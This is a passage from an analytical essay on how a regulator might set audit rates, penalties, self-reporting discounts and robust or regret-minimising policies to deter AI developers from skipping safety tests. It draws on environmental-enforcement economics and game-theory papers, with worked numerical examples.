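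Suppose that of the $4 million a developer saves by skipping its tests, $3 million is staff time and $1 million is the cost of delay. If automation halves the staff cost every year, the total falls to $2.5 million in the second year and $1.75 million in the third, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.175. A regulator that stays at 0.4 wastes less than $0.3 million a round. But if in the third year the developer's models become good enough at biology to need a new set of tests costing $3 million, the threshold rises to 0.475. With the regulator still at 0.4, the developer skips its tests, and the regulator loses $48.4 million a round until it reacts. A regulator with an out-of-date estimate therefore loses much more when new tests raise the developer's costs than when automation lowers them.

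Drift affects the theorems in different ways. The T^(2/3) guarantee for one obligation survives, because it allows developers to arrive in any order. But it compares the regulator only with the best fixed audit rate, and when costs move a lot, even the best fixed rate may be wasteful. To keep up, the regulator could start learning afresh whenever costs change. If they change S times at even intervals, counting the start as one, the regret is about

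S × (T/S)^(2/3) = S^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If costs change every year for five years, this is about 23 over 50 rounds, so the average regret rises from 0.27 to 0.46. The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows when costs have changed, but the regulator may find out only when a developer that used to comply stops complying.

Bollini and colleagues' algorithm has a bigger problem, because it assumes that types come from one fixed distribution. It permanently discards any policy that looks clearly worse than the best. If compliance costs were low in the early rounds, it might discard high audit rates as a waste of money and could not return to them when a new set of tests made them necessary.

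Treating each new cost level as a new type doesn't restore the guarantee either. If the costs of three types change every year, there are 15 types after five years, and K²√T rises from 64 to about 1,600.

Changing costs also weaken the best protection against patient developers, which was for the regulator to wait before acting on what they do. With one decision a year, even the 25-round wait in the simplest example would last 25 years. By then, the regulator would be acting on the cost of testing models that are no longer in use.

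## Audit rules that do not depend on developers' costs

With only ten developers, whose costs keep changing, the regulator may do better to audit often enough to deter any developer it is likely to meet than to look for each developer's threshold. This would mean auditing most developers more often than is needed to make them comply.

### Paying for too many audits

Suppose the regulator is confident that no developer saves more than $9 million by skipping its tests. In the running example, the detection rate times the penalty is $10 million, so an audit rate of 0.9 deters everyone. If all ten developers have a threshold of 0.4, the regulator pays for nine audits a year when four would be enough. At $1 million each, the five extra audits cost $5 million a year. A single violation caused by trying too low a rate costs about $50 million, as much as ten years of extra audits.

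Ten years is optimistic because it assumes that one violation reveals the threshold of all ten developers. If the regulator has to test each developer separately and each test ends in a violation, learning costs about $500 million, which takes a century to recoup.

The regulator could lower the audit rate slightly and hope to stop before the developer no longer complies. Suppose it thinks a developer's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and it tries a rate of 0.8. With probability 8/9 the developer complies, and the regulator saves $0.1 million a round for as long as the threshold stays the same. With probability 1/9 the developer skips its tests, and the regulator loses about $46 million more than it would have at 0.9. The expected savings take 58 rounds to cover the expected loss.

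This rule still needs an upper limit on compliance costs, since a developer that would save $9.5 million by skipping its tests would skip them every time at an audit rate of 0.9. But an upper limit is easier to estimate than each developer's actual cost, and overestimating it adds little to the regulator's spending. For another $1 million a year, the regulator could audit all ten developers every time and would not need the limit.

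### When audits are expensive

The comparison changes if audits cost more, or if they also take up the developer's staff time and cause delays. The table shows what it costs to audit ten developers at 0.9 instead of 0.4, and how long learning takes to pay off if each violation costs $50 million.

| Cost of one audit | Excess cost a year | Years to recover one violation | Years to recover ten violations |
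|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to the regulator | $5 million | 10 | 100 |
| $1 million to the regulator, $5 million to the developer | $30 million | 1.7 | 17 |
| $10 million to the regulator | $50 million | 1 | 10 |

The developer's burden is the hardest of these costs to measure, because its responses don't reveal it.

A shortage of experts may limit audits more than money does. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If they all recruit from the same small pool, a regulator might have enough staff for only four thorough audits a year. Spreading those staff over nine audits would cut each audit's chance of detecting a violation from 0.5 to about 0.22, if that chance is proportional to the time spent. The overall chance of catching a violator would be 0.2 either way,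 so the five extra audits would not increase deterrence.

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) gives another reason to prefer a few thorough audits. Firms can spend money on making themselves hard to inspect, for example by adding clean but useless sections to a factory to waste inspectors' time. In the model, firms spend more on this when inspections are frequent and less when they are thorough, so inspecting more often can increase pollution. A developer could similarly hide that it skipped one test by reporting hundreds of routine ones.

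### Higher penalties

A larger penalty lowers every threshold, which also reduces the cost of not knowing them. If the penalty in the running example rose from $20 million to $200 million, the threshold for a developer that saves $4 million would fall to 0.04, and an audit rate of 0.09 would deter savings of up to $9 million. The excess audits for ten developers would cost $0.5 million a year instead of $5 million.

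Gary Becker analysed this trade-off in 1968. In that essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he asks how many offences a society should permit, and looks for the spending and punishments that minimise its total loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection to a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Both cost an offender $1,000 on average, but the larger fine needs much less policing. If offenders care only about the average cost, the best fine is the largest one they can pay.

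Polinsky and Shavell also describe a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, which a regulator can set without knowing developers' costs. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had noted this rule in 1789. In the running example, an audit rate of 0.4 catches a violator 20% of the time, so the fine for a violation that does $50 million of harm would be $250 million. A developer would then skip its tests only if that saved it more than $50 million. The regulator has to know the harm instead of the cost, and the harm from a catastrophe is hardly easier to know.

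Statutory caps rule out such penalties under most current laws, and even without a cap a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $50 million in assets loses at most $25 million on average from an audit with a detection rate of 0.5. If it saves $4 million by skipping its tests, an audit rate below 0.16 won't deter it, however large the statutory penalty. Heyes cites evidence that large American companies have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

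Companies also fight large penalties. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, as saying that four out of five of his decisions were contested in court. If skipping one test carries the maximum penalty, the penalty gives a developer that skips one no reason to run the others. *Certainty of Punishment* adds that threats can weaken managers' own wish to obey the law, and cites studies in which coercive enforcement reduced compliance.

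### Heavier audits for past violators

A regulator that can't raise the penalty can still punish a violator by auditing it more often later. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this idea in 1988 to explain why American factories mostly obeyed environmental rules despite tiny fines. According to figures that Heyes takes from Harrington, Connecticut recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and those penalties averaged $221.

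In Harrington's model, an agency puts firms into a good group, which it seldom inspects, and a bad group, which it inspects often. A firm caught violating in the good group moves to the bad one, and a firm found complying in the bad group may move back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students. In one version, the good group had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the bad group had a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Complying cost 200 a period. A participant found complying in the bad group had a 90% chance of returning to the good one.

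The average fine in the bad group is only 150, less than the cost of complying, but a firm can leave the group only by complying. If a firm values each period at 90% of the one before, its total expected cost starting from the bad group is about 877 if it complies there and 1,500 if it never does. Once back in the good group, where the average fine is 10, it violates again, so it complies only about 31% of the time overall. The students complied in 63% of their decisions in the bad group and 11% in the good one, a much smaller difference than the 100% and zero that the model predicts.

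Compliance a third of the time may be a real achievement in pollution control, but it would be a disaster in AI safety testing. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that Harrington's scheme has no advantage when the goal is full compliance. Complying costs the same in both groups, so a firm that would comply in the bad group loses nothing by being sent there. The threat of being sent there would have some force against AI developers if the audits themselves were a burden.

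The scheme also depends on costs. Harrington assumed that all firms were identical and that the agency knew their compliance costs. Raymond (1999) shows in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's results may not hold without these assumptions. The agency also needs accurate inspections. Cason and Gangadharan note that if the scheme has a third group that firms can never leave, false accusations eventually put every firm in it.

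In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman offer a different explanation for Harrington's puzzle. Suppose a developer would have to spend $15 million to comply with each of two rules, and is sure to be fined $10 million for each one it breaks. It breaks both and pays $20 million. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the developer accepts, because it then pays only $15 million. But a developer that could comply for less than $10 million per rule, and would have obeyed both, would accept the same deal and break one. The regulator therefore has to know roughly how costs are distributed among developers before it offers such deals.

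### Lower penalties for violators who come forward

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study a regulator that charges violators less if they report themselves. At an audit rate of 0.4, a violator in the running example pays $4 million on average. The regulator could offer to settle for slightly less than $4 million with any developer that admits at once to skipping its tests. A developer that saves $7 million by skipping them gains about $3 million on average whether it confesses or risks an audit, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

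Kaplow and Shavell point out that the regulator saves the expense of detecting violators who confess, and that those violators face a definite penalty instead of the risk of one. For AI, the early warning is probably worth more than either of these benefits, because the regulator could order the missing tests before much of the $50 million of harm occurred.

To set the discount, the regulator needs to know the average penalty, p × d × F, but not the developer's cost. Setting it with too high or too low an estimate of the detection rate, d, causes problems. If d is really 0.3, a violator that stays silent expects to pay only $2.4 million, so it won't confess for $4 million. If d is 0.7, it expects to pay $5.6 million, and developers that save between $4 million and $5.6 million by skipping their tests will start skipping them and confessing.

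The offer can also fail if confessing drives customers away. If $19 million of the $20 million penalty comes from lost business, a public confession costs the developer $19 million even if the regulator waives the fine, while keeping quiet costs it only $4 million on average. To make confessing worthwhile, the regulator would have to keep some confessions confidential, which customers might reasonably resent.

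### Planning for the worst response

A robust policy works for every case within a given range. Auditing at 0.9 because costs might be as high as $9 million is one example. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader that prepares for any response that gives the follower a payoff within δ of its best. The response may fall short of the best for any reason, such as the leader misjudging the follower's payoffs or the follower misreading the policy.

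At an audit rate of 0.4, a developer that would save $4 million by skipping its tests is indifferent between running and skipping them, so a small error could lead it to skip. To guard against errors of up to δ = $1 million, the regulator raises the rate to 0.5, which costs $0.1 million a round. If δ is $5 million, the rate is 0.9 again. Gan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the cost of this protection is at most proportional to δ when δ is small. In large games, finding even an approximately optimal robust policy is NP-hard, but this does not prevent the regulator from choosing a single audit rate. The regulator still needs a rough estimate of c and a limit on its error.

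*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) covers games with several moves in which the leader knows only a range for each of the follower's payoffs. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) lists other approaches, including minimising the leader's largest possible regret and guarding against errors in the assumed distribution of payoffs.

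These criteria can lead to opposite policies if some developers may be impossible to deter. Suppose compliance costs could be as high as $12 million and the regulator gains nothing from catching a violation. In the worst case, the developer's costs are $12 million and it will skip its tests at any audit rate. A regulator that prepares only for this case never audits, to save money, so developers that it could easily have deterred skip their tests too. A regulator that minimises its largest possible regret audits every time, because this wastes at most $1 million a round, whereas any lower rate risks a regret of about $50 million.

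### Minimising regret when incentives are unknown

Regret can also mislead a regulator if it is calculated as though developers would have behaved the same way under different audit rules. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2011) illustrates this with a police chief who can enforce a speed limit heavily or lightly. If drivers speed, the chief's payoff is 0.19 from heavy enforcement and 0.2 from light. If they don't, the payoffs are 0.7 and 1. Light enforcement is better in both cases, so a standard regret-minimising method settles on it. Everyone then speeds, and the chief gets 0.2. If the chief instead commits to heavy enforcement on 20% of days, drivers have no reason to speed, and the chief's average payoff is 0.94.

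Blocki and colleagues therefore measure regret by comparing the chief's results with what would have happened if drivers had adapted. They assume that each driver, like a tourist on a short visit, reacts to the events of at most k days and is then replaced by someone who remembers nothing. The chief can minimise this regret without knowing what drivers want. A developer with a long memory fits this assumption less well.

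The method is also hard to compute. If the defender sees only signals of what the other side did, no efficient algorithm can minimise regret in every game of this kind unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. A slightly stronger theorem in the paper has lost its support because it assumed a version of the exponential time hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The main hardness result doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

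The number of rounds limits an AI regulator far more than computing power does. Suppose the regulator bases each decision only on whether it audited in each of the last three rounds. There are eight possible histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which a computer can easily handle. But the paper's regret bound is then more than 150 divided by the fourth root of T, the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing until after hundreds of millions of rounds.

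### Permanent auditors

A permanent audit team, such as the one California's AB 1 proposes, in effect fixes the audit rate at 1. The regulator then has no audit rate to learn, but it doesn't know the share of violations the auditors detect, d. A developer complies if it would save at most d × F by violating, where F is the penalty. With a penalty of $20 million, the team has to detect at least 45% of violations to deter a developer that saves $9 million, and at least 20% to deter one that saves $4 million. The regulator can test its own auditors with planted violations, which is much safer than testing developers with low audit rates.

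If each team cost $3 million a year, covering ten developers would cost $30 million, compared with $9 million for random audits at a rate of 0.9. The extra money could be well spent if auditors who work inside a company notice more. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the largest saving that audits can deter from $10 million to $16 million. But auditors who spend years at one company may come to share its views. They also still have to choose which tests to examine closely, preferably at random.

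Constant monitoring may not be enough if violators can adapt. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can pay to redesign its violation after being caught and punished, so that the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are limited, the game has three possible equilibria: the firm complies, it does harm until the regulator recognises the harm, or it keeps redesigning its violation.

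A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a violation earns a firm $1 million a month, the sanction is $2 million and a redesign costs $1 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting the violation each month, the firm earns $10 million on average before it is caught, so it pays the sanction, redesigns and carries on. Raising the monthly chance to 30% triples the number of cases the regulator handles but doesn't reduce the harm, because the firm still earns an average of $3.3 million for every $3 million it spends on the sanction and redesign. If the chance is above one in three, redesigning is no longer profitable and the firm stops once it is caught. If it is above one in two, the firm never starts, because it expects to earn less than the sanction.

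Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. If the firm also uses AI to make redesigns cheaper, that level rises. In the example, halving the cost of a redesign raises the necessary chance of detection from 33% to 40%. A developer that writes its own safety framework could redesign fairly easily, by replacing a test it was caught skipping with a weaker one.

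Human reviewers can become the bottleneck when AI does the monitoring. Suppose an AI system flags 100 cases, of which ten are real violations, and reviewers have time to check 20 at random. They would find two violations on average. If the system raised 30 false alarms instead of 90, they would find five on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the system searches.

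### What heavy auditing wastes

Unnecessary audits take up the time of experts who could make other audits more thorough or investigate suspicious incidents. In the Gujarat experiment, such targeted inspections worked much better than random ones.

Heavy auditing may also keep small companies out of the market. Suppose a new developer expects to earn $7 million a year before safety costs, its tests cost $4 million, and each audit costs it $5 million in staff time and delays. It enters if the audit rate is 0.4, because its safety costs then average $6 million, but stays out if the rate is 0.9, because they average $8.5 million. The extra $2.5 million would make little difference to a large competitor.

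Learning is much more attractive when there are many firms and each violation does little harm. Suppose there are 1,000 small companies, each audit costs $10,000 and each violation does $50,000 of harm. Auditing with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4 still wastes $5 million a year, but the regulator's experiments could now cause 100 violations and a year of savings on audits would make up for the harm.

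Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Dynamic Monitoring*, find that a monitor's need for data keeps it vigilant and lowers the rate of violations. This could help a regulator that can't commit to an audit rate, because it has less reason to cancel audits if it also learns from each one.

A regulator of frontier AI can still learn about costs without trying low audit rates. It could start at 0.9 and reduce the rate only when evidence, such as audited accounts or a developer's choice from a menu, lowers its upper limit on costs. For example, if automated testing brought that limit down from $9 million to $5 million, a rate of 0.5 would be enough, and the regulator would learn this without any developer skipping a test.
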